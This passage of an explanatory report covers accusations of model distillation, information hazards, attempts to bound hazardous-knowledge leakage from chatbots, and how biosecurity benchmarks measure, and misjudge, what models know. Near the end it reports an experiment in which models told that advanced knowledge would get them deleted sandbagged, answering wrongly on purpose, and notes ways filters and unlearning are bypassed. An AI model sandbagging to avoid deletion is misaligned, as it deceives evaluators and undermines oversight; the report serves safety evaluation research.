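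Moonshot had already denied copying. In July Huang Zhenxin, who runs its enterprise business, said that the performance of its new model, Kimi K3, came mainly from original changes to the architecture (李, 2026, *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*). The same article reports that Dean Ball of OpenAI, who had publicly attacked K3, conceded that distillation could not account for its performance. A Moonshot employee, Randy Xia, mocked the accusation by pointing out that K3 had come out only 15 days after Fable 5 (华尔街见闻, *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*). The timing makes it unlikely that K3 owes most of its ability to Fable 5, but Moonshot could have trained most of K3 earlier and used Fable 5's answers in a last round of fine-tuning.

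Alibaba had not responded to a request for comment when Chen and Zhang wrote about the accusation in June (*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, 2026). China's commerce ministry called the American accusations groundless, saying that distillation is a neutral technique and that some American companies have used it on Chinese models (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026). The foreign ministry said that China's progress came from self-reliance. But Stan pointed out that neither the ministry nor, as far as anyone knew, the companies had answered the agencies' specific allegations (*China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, 2026).

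Outsiders can check little of the case against the companies. In July, researchers complained that there was no evidence for the claims about K3 (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). The agencies' later document is more detailed, but its dates are inconsistent. It places DeepSeek's copying between late 2024 and mid-2025, but it lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 as one of the copied models, and Anthropic released that model in September 2025.

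The House committees repeat the accusation and attribute it to federal investigations. They requested documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, American companies that use Chinese models, rather than from the accused developers. They also received classified briefings, which the public cannot examine. Large-scale querying probably took place, since Anthropic can see its own logs. How much the Chinese models gained from it is far less certain.

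Some security concepts still apply to this kind of copying. False accounts and broken terms of use make the access unauthorised, and a company can monitor its users for it. But limiting how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights would not help, because the answers go out through the normal service and take up much less space than the weights. A billion tokens of English text fill about 4 gigabytes, while a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the size of K3, would fill about 2,800 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. The original developer has lost no file and cannot point to the part of the rival's weights that came from its model. Closing the accounts stops further copying but does not change the rival's model.

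The NSA, CISA and the FBI also recommend that companies slightly alter their models' answers when they suspect copying, to make the answers less useful as training data. This is closer to running a decoy server than to blocking access. If a company suspects the wrong person, an honest customer will get worse answers.

It is less clear whether distillation has spread hazardous knowledge. The abilities the agencies list include legal work, creative writing, mathematics and software engineering, but not biology or chemistry. Software skills can help with cyberattacks. But if a model refuses to discuss weapons, a rival has no dangerous answers to copy. Anthropic warns that copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. A rival's model might also learn chemistry from its own training data and become better at reasoning about it by imitating a stronger model. This is plausible, but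 the published accusations don't show that it has happened.

### When knowledge itself is the danger

If a rival copies a company's model, the company can complain that the rival took something valuable, but nobody can make that complaint when a chatbot explains published science. The law seldom treats knowledge itself as dangerous, whoever holds it, and the nearest precedent is the law on nuclear weapons information.

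The US Atomic Energy Act defines "restricted data" as all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of the nuclear material they need, or the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has removed the data from the category. Information usually becomes an official secret when the government owns or controls it and an official classifies it. Restricted data is secret without such a decision, so people often call it "born secret". Read literally, the definition covers even a weapon design that a physicist works out alone at home.

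The US government relied on this law in *United States v. Progressive* (1979). *The Progressive*, a political magazine, was about to print an article by Howard Morland, a freelance writer, on how hydrogen bombs work. Morland said everything in it came from public sources. The government replied that public information can become dangerous when someone collects and combines it.

In March 1979 Judge Robert Warren temporarily barred the magazine from printing the article. He accepted that much of the information was public and that nobody could build a bomb at home from it. But he concluded that the article contained vital concepts he could not find in public sources. He thought the article might help a medium-sized country develop a weapon faster by giving it "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys".

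The ban lasted about six months. In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter by another amateur researcher that contained similar information, and the government dropped the case. *The Progressive* published the article in its November issue. No higher court decided whether the government could suppress an article assembled from public sources, so the case is a weak legal precedent.

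Warren's concern about blind alleys applies well to chatbots, but his remedy does not. A judge can read a manuscript and forbid a magazine to print it, but a chatbot writes a new answer for each user, so a judge has no text to review in advance. A "born secret" rule would also do far more damage in biology than in nuclear research. The US government controlled nearly all nuclear work in the country when Congress created restricted data in 1946, whereas hospitals, universities and drug companies all over the world depend on virology.

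The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the wider problem in *Information Hazards* (2011). He defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that could cause harm or help someone cause it. The information need not be secret or owned by anyone, so the definition covers a chatbot's explanation of published science as well as a stolen weapon design.

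Bostrom's categories help explain how published knowledge can be dangerous. A "data hazard" comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly pathogen, while an "idea hazard" comes from a general idea, even without the details. An "attention hazard" arises when someone draws attention to a dangerous fact or idea, even if it is already known. An attacker has many methods to consider and may waste years on bad ones, so a person who points out the most promising one can do harm without revealing anything new.

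Calling something an information hazard does not settle whether to suppress it, because the same information may do more good than harm. The concept also does not provide a way to measure the danger. It is useful here mainly because it lets people discuss the risk without implying that anything was stolen.

### Is it a leak if the knowledge is already public?

Many people object that a model trained on public text can tell an attacker only what the attacker could have looked up anyway. For individual facts, they are often right. Withholding a formula that appears in every chemistry textbook will annoy students and barely slow down an attacker. The textbook may even be the better source, since a chatbot can be confidently wrong. Anthropic accepts the objection for such facts, and its strictest safeguards do not aim to block commonly available ones.

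The objection is weaker when a model helps with a whole task. A search for a laboratory method may return hundreds of papers that disagree, some out of date and most written for specialists. A novice lacks the expertise to choose the right one. A model can choose one and explain the steps that the paper leaves out because specialists already know them. Morland's sources may have been public, but he spent months finding them and working out how they fitted together.

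Troubleshooting can provide information that was never public. Books explain how yeast works, but not why a particular loaf collapsed last night, which depends on the baker's oven, flour and mistakes. Given those details, a model can apply general knowledge to the problem, as an experienced baker would. It can do the same for someone whose laboratory work has failed, even if every principle it uses comes from an undergraduate textbook.

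The value of this help depends on who receives it. A professional virologist may gain little from a summary of the literature, and a novice may understand the explanation but still fail in the lab. Only uplift trials, which compare what people can do with and without a model, can measure how much it helps. If the model makes no difference, the objection is right in practice, and even an alarming answer may be no more dangerous than published sources.

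The objection that an attacker could look the information up anyway does not apply to unpublished knowledge. When Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in widely used cryptography in 2026, those weaknesses had not been published anywhere.

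## Can the leakage be bounded mathematically, as privacy loss can?

Leakage can be bounded in principle, but the guarantee would make a model much less useful, and the developer would need to know things that it usually can't find out. Differential privacy provides such a guarantee for personal data. It lets a statistics office publish survey results and prove that they reveal very little about any one person's answers. The US standards agency NIST says that large technology companies and the Census Bureau have deployed it successfully. In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) looked for an equivalent for hazardous knowledge.

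### Judging what the user has learned

Most tests of a chatbot's safeguards check, one reply at a time, whether the tester can make the model produce something forbidden. Glukhov and colleagues call someone with this aim a security adversary. An inferential adversary wants the answer to a forbidden question and can piece it together from several replies, even if none of them contains it. Similarly, someone who asks a few friends about their plans for Saturday may work out that there is going to be a surprise party, even if none of them mentions one.

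A model can therefore pass every test against security adversaries and still give an inferential adversary what they want. The published version of the paper, *Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2025), found that models behind several filters, including a model that had gone through unlearning, still leaked measurable amounts of proxy knowledge. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) describes a similar problem with secrets in a model's prompt, where harmless replies can carry information about a secret that the model correctly refuses to reveal.

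### Putting a number on a leak

Suppose someone has ten keys and wants to know which one opens a cabinet. A chatbot's replies raise their confidence in the right key from 10% to 90%. Someone else has a thousand keys, and the replies raise their confidence in the right one from 0.1% to 0.9%. Both people are nine times as confident as before, so a measure based only on the ratio would score both leaks the same, even though the first person will probably open the cabinet and the second almost certainly won't.

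Glukhov and colleagues therefore multiply the logarithm of the ratio by the person's final confidence. They call the result impermissible information leakage:

leakage = p(after) × ln(p(after) / p(before))

Here p is the person's confidence in the correct answer, and ln is the natural logarithm, so the result is in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits, and one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

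| Confidence before | Confidence after | Leakage in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.98 |
| 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.53 |
| 0.85 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.18 |

In the last row, the replies have made the person less confident in the right answer, as a fluent but wrong answer from a chatbot might. *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (2025), which covers leaks from computer systems in general, argues that such a negative result is a gain for privacy, because the adversary would have done better to rely on what they already knew.

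The formula suits multiple-choice questions, which have one right answer. Glukhov and colleagues took theirs from WMDP, a test of proxy knowledge. They measured another language model's confidence, which, unlike a person's, they could read directly as a set of probabilities. Being 90% sure of one fact is also very different from having a 90% chance of finishing a difficult laboratory project.

### A limit on each reply

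Once a leak can be measured, a developer can try to keep it within a limit, ε (epsilon). Glukhov and colleagues define a guarantee that the expected leakage stays within ε, whatever the attacker asks and whichever of a given set of beliefs the attacker starts with. "Expected" means averaged over the replies the model might give, since a chatbot chooses its words partly at random.

An attacker can ask many questions, and nobody could check every possible combination of them. The researchers instead prove that a limit on single replies also limits the total over k replies:

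total leakage ≤ k × ε + a term for dependence between the replies

The second term is there because two replies can each be harmless and still reveal a secret together. Suppose one reply contains a random number, and another contains a safe's combination plus that number. Neither reply alone reveals anything about the combination, but anyone who has both can subtract the first from the second to get it.

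The term is zero if the replies are independent once the true answer is fixed, or if the model always answers a given question the same way. Otherwise the developer has to estimate it, which would be hard in a subject like biology, where so many facts are related. The theorem also assumes that the attacker's questions are fixed in advance, but a real person reads each reply before choosing the next question.

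To keep each reply within the limit, Glukhov and colleagues propose a mechanism that works like a lottery. It sends the model's reply with probability t and otherwise sends an empty one:

t = ε / (the most that a reply could leak)

If a reply could leak 2 nats at worst and the limit is 0.1, then t is 0.05, so the model may answer one time in twenty. If the limit is higher than the worst possible leak, the model can always answer.

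Some attackers learn much more than the average. One in twenty gets the full 2 nats from the first question, and the rest get nothing. If the mechanism makes a fresh draw each time, an attacker who asks 14 times has a 51% chance of getting at least one answer. This does not break the guarantee, which allows 1.4 nats on average over 14 replies, but a developer trying to prevent a catastrophe would care about the attackers who get an answer. To keep the total within 0.1 nats over 20 replies, the developer would have to lower the limit to 0.005 nats per reply, and the model could then answer only one time in 400.

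### What honest users lose

A model that decides at random whether to answer is as likely to refuse an honest user as a malicious one. If it answers one time in twenty, honest users lose 95% of its value, assuming that an empty reply is worth nothing to them.

A developer could use the lottery only for dangerous topics, which would spare people who ask about cooking but not people who work on vaccines. It could also create a new leak. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, warn that refusing to answer a question can itself disclose something. If a model refuses only when a question comes close to a dangerous answer, an attacker can infer from the refusal that they are on the right track.

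A cleverer mechanism might waste fewer replies, but Glukhov and colleagues prove a ceiling for every mechanism that meets their guarantee. It applies to honest users who, like the attacker, want to learn the answer to some question:

value to an honest user ≤ ε + what the dangerous answer leaves open + shift towards harmless answers

The middle term is the uncertainty about the user's question that would remain for someone who already knew the dangerous answer. This term is large for a baker asking why their bread didn't rise, because knowing how to make a nerve agent doesn't help answer that question, so the bound allows a full reply. The term is zero for a vaccine researcher who needs the same fact an attacker wants. The researcher can then learn little more than ε, unless the reply also makes the attacker more confident in a harmless answer.

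This kind of safety therefore makes the model less useful mainly for people whose work overlaps with an attacker's. The proof applies only to mechanisms that guarantee a limit on leakage in the worst case. A safeguard that only makes misuse harder guarantees less, so it can leave the model more useful.

### What the developer would have to know

The guarantee covers only the forbidden questions and answers that the developer has listed. Such a list is easier to write when the secret is a document. *Answer-Only Disclosure* (2026) describes a ledger for people who use online language models with private documents. Each answer has a budget in nats, the budgets add up over successive answers, and the system keeps a separate account for each document. A random six-digit code carries about 13.8 nats, and with a budget of 4 nats, the chance of guessing it is at most 34%. Nobody could keep a similar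 account for everything that might help someone spread a disease, especially since developers don't know everything their models can explain.

A program that judges each reply by its meaning may not be able to replace the list. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) argues that this problem can be undecidable, meaning that no procedure could settle every case. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, 2025) proves that for some language models, no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. The proof rules out an efficient prompt filter that works for every model, but it does not show that a filter on any particular chatbot will fail.

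The developer also has to make assumptions about what attackers already believe. Replies that leave someone 90% confident leak 1.98 nats if they started at 10%, but only 0.05 if they started at 85%. The developer can't tell where each attacker started, so it has to plan for the most ignorant attacker it considers possible. Someone who starts with one chance in a million of being right and ends up certain has gained 13.8 nats. With a limit of 0.1 nats, the model could answer that person only once in 138 times. The possible gain keeps growing as the starting confidence approaches zero, so a developer that wanted to cover every possible attacker could never let the model answer.

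Finally, someone has to count each person's questions. A person who starts at 10% can gain at most about 2.3 nats, however many replies they receive, so a limit of 0.1 nats per reply guarantees nothing after about 23 replies. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) derives a minimum number of questions that an attacker needs, given how many bits each reply leaks.

Both calculations work only if a developer can tell which questions come from the same person. This seems hard, given that Anthropic blamed three Chinese companies for 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Rival developers also don't pool their counts, and nobody counts the questions people ask open-weight models on their own computers.

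### A guarantee that needs no list

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a method that compares several models instead of relying on a list. The method picks one model at random, draws a reply from it, and calculates each model's probability of producing that reply. It then sends the reply with a probability equal to the average for the few models least likely to produce it, divided by the average for all the models.

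Suppose there are three models, and the method uses the two lowest probabilities. If the models had a 10%, 2% and 2% chance of producing a reply, the reply has about a 43% chance of passing. A reply that only one of the models could have produced never passes. If the method rejects R replies in a row, it gives no answer.

Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of an unsafe reply is at most R times the average chance for the safest models in the group. The bound holds for any definition of "unsafe", even if nobody knows which models are the safe ones. The method suits cases where one model has a fault that the others lack, such as a tendency to hide security flaws in the code it writes.

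The method suits hazardous knowledge less well, because models from different developers have learned much the same chemistry from similar internet data and may give the same dangerous answer. A developer could add models that had never learned the dangerous parts of chemistry, but the group would then answer questions about those parts little better than the added models could alone. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails if all the models give unsafe replies, and that leakage can build up over repeated questions. They add that even harmless models may agree too rarely, in which case the method often gives no answer.

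### Why differential privacy does not hide facts

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect what a data holder publishes. Dwork and Roth illustrate the idea with a survey about embarrassing behaviour. Each person flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If it lands heads, they flip again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails.

People who have done the embarrassing thing say "yes" 75% of the time, and everyone else says it 25% of the time. A "yes" therefore proves little about the person who gave it. But the researcher knows the odds of the coin flips and can correct for them. If 40% of the answers are "yes", about 30% of the people have probably done it.

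The formal definition compares two databases that differ in a single record. For any set of possible outputs:

Pr(output with the record) ≤ e^ε × Pr(output without it) + δ

The same must hold with the two databases swapped. A small ε means that adding or removing one record hardly changes the probabilities, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. In the coin survey, changing one person's true answer changes the probability of a "yes" by at most a factor of three, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1, and δ is zero.

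This definition excludes general knowledge by design. If a medical survey shows that smoking causes cancer, an insurer may charge a smoker more. Differential privacy does not count this harm as a leak, because the survey would have reached the same conclusion without his record.

Dwork and Roth rejected the alternative of comparing what an analyst believes about a person before and after seeing the data, because no informative database could pass such a test. An analyst who believed that everyone has two left feet would learn otherwise from the data, and so would change their beliefs about every person in it. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) makes the same objection.

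Glukhov and colleagues measure leakage with this kind of comparison. They are right to include general knowledge, since it is what makes a chatbot's answer dangerous, but doing so brings in a difficulty that privacy researchers had avoided. Encryption lets the intended reader understand a message that an eavesdropper can't. In data analysis, as Dwork and Roth point out, the honest analyst and the snooper are the same party, so withholding everything from the snooper also withholds it from the analyst. A chatbot's developer has much the same problem when a vaccine researcher and an attacker ask for the same fact.

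Differential privacy also weakens as more records share a fact. If δ is zero and ε is the bound for one record, the bound for a group of k records is k × ε, and a larger bound means weaker protection. With an ε of 0.1, one record can change the probability of an output by a factor of at most 1.11. For a thousand records the factor is e^100, a number with 44 digits, which is practically no limit because probabilities can't exceed 1.

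A model trained with this protection for each paper can therefore still learn a laboratory method that a thousand papers explain, just as it can learn the boiling point of water without any one cookbook. Dwork and Roth consider it desirable that the protection weakens for larger groups, because researchers who replaced all the cancer patients in a survey with healthy teenagers would want the results to change.

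Google trained VaultGemma, a small language model with a billion parameters, from scratch with differential privacy, treating each stretch of 1,024 tokens as a record (Sinha and McKenna, 2025, *VaultGemma*). The guarantee has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most about one in nine billion. Sinha and McKenna say the model has essentially not learned a fact that appears in only one stretch, but can generally supply one that appears in many. By Dwork and Roth's formula for groups, δ, the allowance for exceptions, rises above 1 once a fact appears in 12 stretches, so the guarantee no longer limits what the model can leak about that fact.

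Google's own test found no memorised text in VaultGemma. Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, tested it on about 14,500 passages that each appear at least five times in a public collection of training text. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.7% for a Meta model of the same size and 10.9% for a larger Google model trained similarly but without differential privacy. Diwan and colleagues could not check how often the passages appeared in VaultGemma's own training data, but the results are consistent with the theory and with the guarantee, which never covered text that appears many times.

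The protection also made VaultGemma less capable, with performance about equal to that of ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. This kind of training could hide a dangerous method that appears in one obscure document, without anyone having to find the document first, but it would not reliably hide a method that dozens of papers describe.

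## How do testers find out what a model knows?

Testers ask a model questions whose answers they already know, because nobody can read its knowledge off its weights. The score is easy to misread, since a model can do well without knowing the subject, or know the subject and still do badly.

### The WMDP benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare models. One of the most widely used for hazardous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes 4,157 questions, each with four options and one correct answer. Of these, 2,225 cover cybersecurity, 1,520 biology and 412 chemistry. The full set cost more than $200,000 to develop, and the public release is somewhat smaller.

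Specialists worked out the stages an attacker would have to go through, then wrote questions about the knowledge needed for them. They asked about proxy knowledge, which comes before the most dangerous knowledge, lies close to it or forms part of it. An examiner could learn a good deal about whether someone can crack a safe by asking how ordinary locks work. The specialists left out the most dangerous knowledge itself because publishing questions about it with the correct answers would help attackers.

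The researchers removed 122 biology questions that they judged too sensitive to publish, and later used them to check whether the public questions were a fair substitute. They seem to be, because two open-weight models scored about the same on both sets, before and after the researchers tried to remove the hazardous knowledge. But both sets came from the same project and had the same format, so the check doesn't show how well either set predicts what a model could help someone do.

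Li and colleagues draw firmer conclusions from low scores than from high ones. A model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help an attacker, but one that scores high may still be unable to combine its facts into a working sequence of steps.

### Allowing for lucky guesses

A model that knows nothing will still get about 25% on four-option questions. Suppose a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest at random. Then:

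score = k + (1 − k) / 4

k = (score − 0.25) / 0.75

A score of 50% gives a k of one third. Out of 300 questions, such a model knows 100 answers and guesses the other 200. It gets 50 of the guesses right, for a total of 150 correct answers.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published with the model in November, gives scores on the chemistry questions for Beam and other open-weight models. The scores range from 58.6% to 78.2%, or from about 45% to 71% after the correction. The two highest, 78.2% and 77.5%, differ by only three questions.

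The formula assumes that a model either knows an answer or has no idea. A model that ruled out two wrong options on every question and guessed between the other two would also score 50%, without being sure of any answer. The corrected figure is therefore a rough guide to how much a model knows, and it cannot show which answers the model knew.

### How models compare with virologists

WMDP mostly tests facts. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, covers the practical knowledge virologists use in the laboratory. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development* describes the VCT's questions as experimental scenarios, often with an image, about what went wrong or what to do next. The test's developers chose material that is hard to find by searching the web.

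The version that Reflection AI used has 279 questions, 172 of which need images. Each question has four to ten statements, and a model has to pick every correct statement and no incorrect ones. Guessing hardly helps, because there are 15 possible selections even with four statements, and 1,023 with ten.

This marking also explains why experts score so low. Suppose a question has six statements, and a virologist judges each one correctly 80% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, the virologist gets the whole question right only 26% of the time. To score 58%, someone would have to judge each statement correctly about 91% of the time. The gap between experts and models therefore looks larger in the final scores than it would statement by statement.

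Anthropic gives results for three of its own models in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a report released with the model in September 2026. Reflection AI tested open-weight models on the 107 questions that need no images.

| Model or group | Questions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | With images | 59% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | With images | 58% |
| Claude Opus 5 | With images | 55% |
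| Expert virologists | With images | 22.1% |
| GLM-5.2 (open weights) | Text only | 56.4% |
| Inkling 1T (open weights) | Text only | 55.5% |
| Beam (open weights) | Text only | 52% |
| Kimi K3 (open weights) | Text only | 50.5% |
| Expert virologists | Text only | 21.1% |

SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* puts the model, which OpenAI released to a limited group in June 2026, at about 54%. Later models seem to have changed little in this respect. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the model's chemistry and biology results as only modestly different from those of Mythos 5.1.

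All these models scored more than twice as high as the experts. The open-weight results matter most for leakage, because they show that a good deal of practical virology is already in weights that anyone can download. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well on the text questions as Mythos 5.1 did on the full set. The question sets differ, so the two models may not be equally capable.

Small differences in test scores mean very little. When Anthropic updated the software it uses to run the test, Opus 5's score fell from 59% to 55% and Mythos 5's rose from 56% to 59%, which reversed their order. The test also does not involve any laboratory work.

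### Scores that are too high

Multiple-choice questions often contain clues to the answer. O'Brien and colleagues found that a program could score 46% on the WMDP biology questions by always choosing the longest option. After the correction for guessing, this score would imply that the program knows 28% of the answers, although it contains no information about biology and doesn't use the text of the questions.

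The researchers therefore built two stricter sets. For the first, they gave three language models the answer options without the questions and removed every item that the models could still get right. This left 868 questions. For the second, they measured the probability the model assigned to each answer on its own, instead of showing the options side by side. They adjusted for answer length and counted the most likely answer as the model's choice. They dropped questions that make no sense in this format, such as those with "all of the above" as an option, and kept 1,076.

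The test format can change which safeguard a developer chooses. When O'Brien and colleagues compared ways of keeping biology knowledge out of a model, a safeguard added after training worked best on the first set of questions, while filtering the training data worked best on the second.

Multiple-choice tests also measure whether a model can recognise a correct answer, whereas an attacker needs it to produce one. SecureBio's World-Class Biology test therefore requires written answers. Beam scored lower on this test than on the virology test, with 37.9%, but GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher, with 68% compared to 54%. The two tests use different questions, so these results can't isolate the effect of the format.

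Testers also need a way to mark written answers. Reflection AI had three language models compare each answer with an expert's marking guide, then took the majority verdict. This is quick and cheap, but all three models could make the same mistake. Anthropic plans to retire a test of DNA design partly because its automatic marking may reject designs that would work and accept some that wouldn't. Human experts can disagree with each other. When Anthropic asked chemistry experts to rate Mythos 5.1's help on a scale from 0 to 4, two found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and a third gave it 0.

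### Scores that are too low

A model can seem to know less than it does if a tester marks its refusals as wrong answers. The usual way of running WMDP avoids this. The software compares the probabilities the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D and counts the most probable letter as the model's answer, so the model has no opportunity to write a refusal.

When a test needs a written reply, refusals can hide what a model knows. Anthropic found that refusals lowered Mythos 5.1's scores on tasks related to known biological weapons, so several of its published results come from an earlier "helpful-only" version without the safeguards. Even that version occasionally refused. SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol both with and without its training to refuse. The version without that training set a record on a task about getting DNA orders past sellers' screening, but testing only the version meant for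 release would not have revealed this ability because it would not attempt the task.

Leaving refused questions out of the score is only a partial solution. Beam refused 4.9% of the World-Class Biology questions, and excluding them raises its score from 37.9% to 39.8%, which moves it from eighth to sixth among 13 models. But if a model refuses the hardest questions, excluding them means it is scored on easier questions than the other models.

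Some models also lose marks because of formatting. Reflection AI gave its models an answer template with a dollar sign before the placeholder. Some models copied the dollar sign, so Reflection AI adjusted the marking software, which would otherwise have treated their answers as missing.

A model may also give wrong answers that hide what it knows, which researchers call sandbagging. In a separate experiment, Reflection AI told models that showing advanced knowledge would lead to their deletion. Beam sandbagged often enough for the researchers to study the behaviour, and another model monitoring it could usually detect the sandbagging. A similar model, GLM-5.3-Flash, sandbagged too rarely to measure. The experiment shows that a model can give a wrong answer even when it knows the right one. Because the experiment was designed to provoke sandbagging, it does not show that Beam's ordinary scores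 are too low.

### Tests that have become too easy

A test is saturated when strong models all do so well that their scores are no longer much use for telling them apart. Virology tests are close to this point, even though no model gets near 100%. Anthropic considers a model's ability notable if it matches the expert average of 22.1% on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a level its models passed long ago. SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol outscored every human expert on all four of its knowledge tests.

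Reflection AI ran 13 models on another SecureBio test, which covers laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens. All of them scored between 48.3% and 61%, compared with SecureBio's reference score of 31% for experts. The test had 100 questions, and the top five models scored within one percentage point of each other. Testers can conclude from these results that a model has expert-level knowledge of the questions, but they can't tell which of the top five would be most useful to an attacker.

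Developers then have to rely more on judgement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with Anthropic that its newest model has not reached the company's next biological threshold, but objects that Anthropic does not make clear what higher score would have changed its mind. MCNAIR, a group that reviewed the decision on Mythos 5.1, has asked for new tests built with outside organisations.

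### Damage to safe knowledge

A developer that tries to remove hazardous knowledge from a model also needs to check what else the model has lost. Researchers usually do this with MMLU, a general exam in 57 subjects, including law and history. Very few of its questions are close to the hazardous knowledge, so a model could lose most of its harmless microbiology and still get nearly the same overall score.

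*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2027; released early, in August 2026) extends WMDP to catch this. WMDP++ adds 100 "boundary" questions in biology and 100 in cybersecurity that are safe but similar in subject and technical style to the hazardous ones.

After the researchers applied one removal method to the open-weight model Zephyr-7B, its score on the biology boundary questions fell from 98% to 47%, but its MMLU score fell only from 58.7% to 57.6%. Even on MMLU's own biology questions, its score fell only from 72% to 69%. Anyone who looked only at MMLU would have thought the method did almost no damage.

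The boundary questions also have weaknesses. A language model wrote them, and a human expert checked the cybersecurity questions but not the biology ones. The researchers call them expert-level, but small models answered nearly all correctly before the removal, so the questions may be easier than intended. That makes the damage harder to excuse, because the model could no longer answer questions that had been easy for it.

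### Why a test gives only a lower bound

If a model answers correctly, and luck, clues and hints in the prompt can't explain it, the tester has shown that the model knows the answer. A wrong answer shows only that one attempt failed. A different wording or a more skilled tester might succeed. So, after allowing for guesses and shortcuts:

what the model knows ≥ the most that any tester has drawn out

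Diamant and colleagues tested two methods of removing knowledge from Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta. The model originally scored 69.1% on WMDP's biology questions. The two methods lowered its score to 25.0% and 26.1%, both about what guessing would give. The researchers then made several deliberate attempts to recover the knowledge. The most successful raised the first score to only 28.1%, but the second to 60.1%. The ordinary test had given the two altered models nearly the same score, although the second had kept most of its knowledge and the first may have lost it.

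The researchers had to be careful not to supply the answers themselves. They abandoned one automated technique because its prompts often contained clues or partial answers.

The 28.1% figure is not an upper limit either. For one version of Zephyr-7B, the best recovery attempt scored 41.4%, lower than the 45.6% from simply asking the questions. Even the strongest attack a tester tries may work poorly on the model being tested.

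Li and colleagues had earlier spent more than seven hours of computing on one chip trying to recover an answer from a model after an attempt to remove its hazardous knowledge, and got only gibberish. The original model produced an answer in less than a fiftieth as many steps. The researchers tested only one biology question and one cybersecurity question this way. They also trained a simple program to pick the right answers from the model's internal activity rather than its written output, and it did only slightly better than chance. This is stronger evidence that the knowledge is gone than a refusal would be, but it covers only knowledge stored in a form that such a simple program can read. Testers can also retrain the model briefly to see whether the knowledge returns.

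Scores also depend on how many attempts are allowed. On the DNA screening task, Beam averaged 27.9%, but 51.6% when only the best of three attempts counted. An attacker can also try three times, but may not know which result to use without a marking guide.

Unlike someone investigating a data breach, a model's tester has no original file to compare the model's answers with. If a complete list of hazardous facts existed, the tester could draw 300 at random and, if the model knew none of them, be 95% confident that it knew less than about 1% of the list. Without a list, the tester can only choose questions that seem important, and can't be certain how the model would answer questions that nobody thought to ask.

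### Why some tests stay secret

A test that measures hazardous knowledge more directly is more dangerous to publish. For WMDP, Li and colleagues had two additional experts check every biology and chemistry question for sensitive information, and took legal advice on US export controls. For a study with human participants, Reflection AI's experts left several key items out of the marking guide in case it helped someone cause harm. In nuclear weapons work, a realistic question might contain restricted data, so only people with security clearance could write it, mark it or read the detailed results.

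Secrecy also keeps a test useful. Once the questions and answers are on the internet, a developer may train a model on them, perhaps by accident, and the model can then repeat the answers from memory. To avoid this, Reflection AI used unpublished hacking challenges from the security company Irregular.

When a test's questions are private, outsiders can't look for clues in the options, find errors in the answer key or rerun the test to see whether a different setting changes the score. The longest-answer shortcut in WMDP was found because the questions were public. A private test may have a similar fault that only its owners can find.

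Developers can explain how they ran a test without publishing its questions. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts to produce STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. It covers what a test measures, how the developer ran it and how the result affected the developer's decisions. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) compares three developers' reports from that spring with the standard, to identify where more detail would help readers. More detailed reports make a badly designed test easier to spot, but readers still have to trust the score the developer reports.

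An outside tester with access to the model can also check the score. OpenAI switched off its biological content filters for SecureBio and gave it a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without refusals. SecureBio kept control of its own methods. This is much better than relying on OpenAI alone, but SecureBio could do it only because OpenAI agreed. For open-weight models, anyone with enough computing power can run the public tests without asking the developer, but they still need the owners' permission to run private tests.

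## Does access to a model make people more able to do dangerous work?

Models clearly help people answer questions and write plans about dangerous biology. Nobody has shown that they make novices much better at laboratory work. However, the only large laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, and no published laboratory trial seems to have tested trained biologists.

Leaked knowledge does harm only if somebody can use it. A model's high score on the Virology Capabilities Test does not show that a novice using the model could think of the right question, notice a wrong answer and do the work by hand. When models began to outscore biologists on such tests, it was still unclear whether novices could use them to do laboratory work they could not otherwise do, according to a post for the evaluation group METR (2026) by a co-author of the largest trial.

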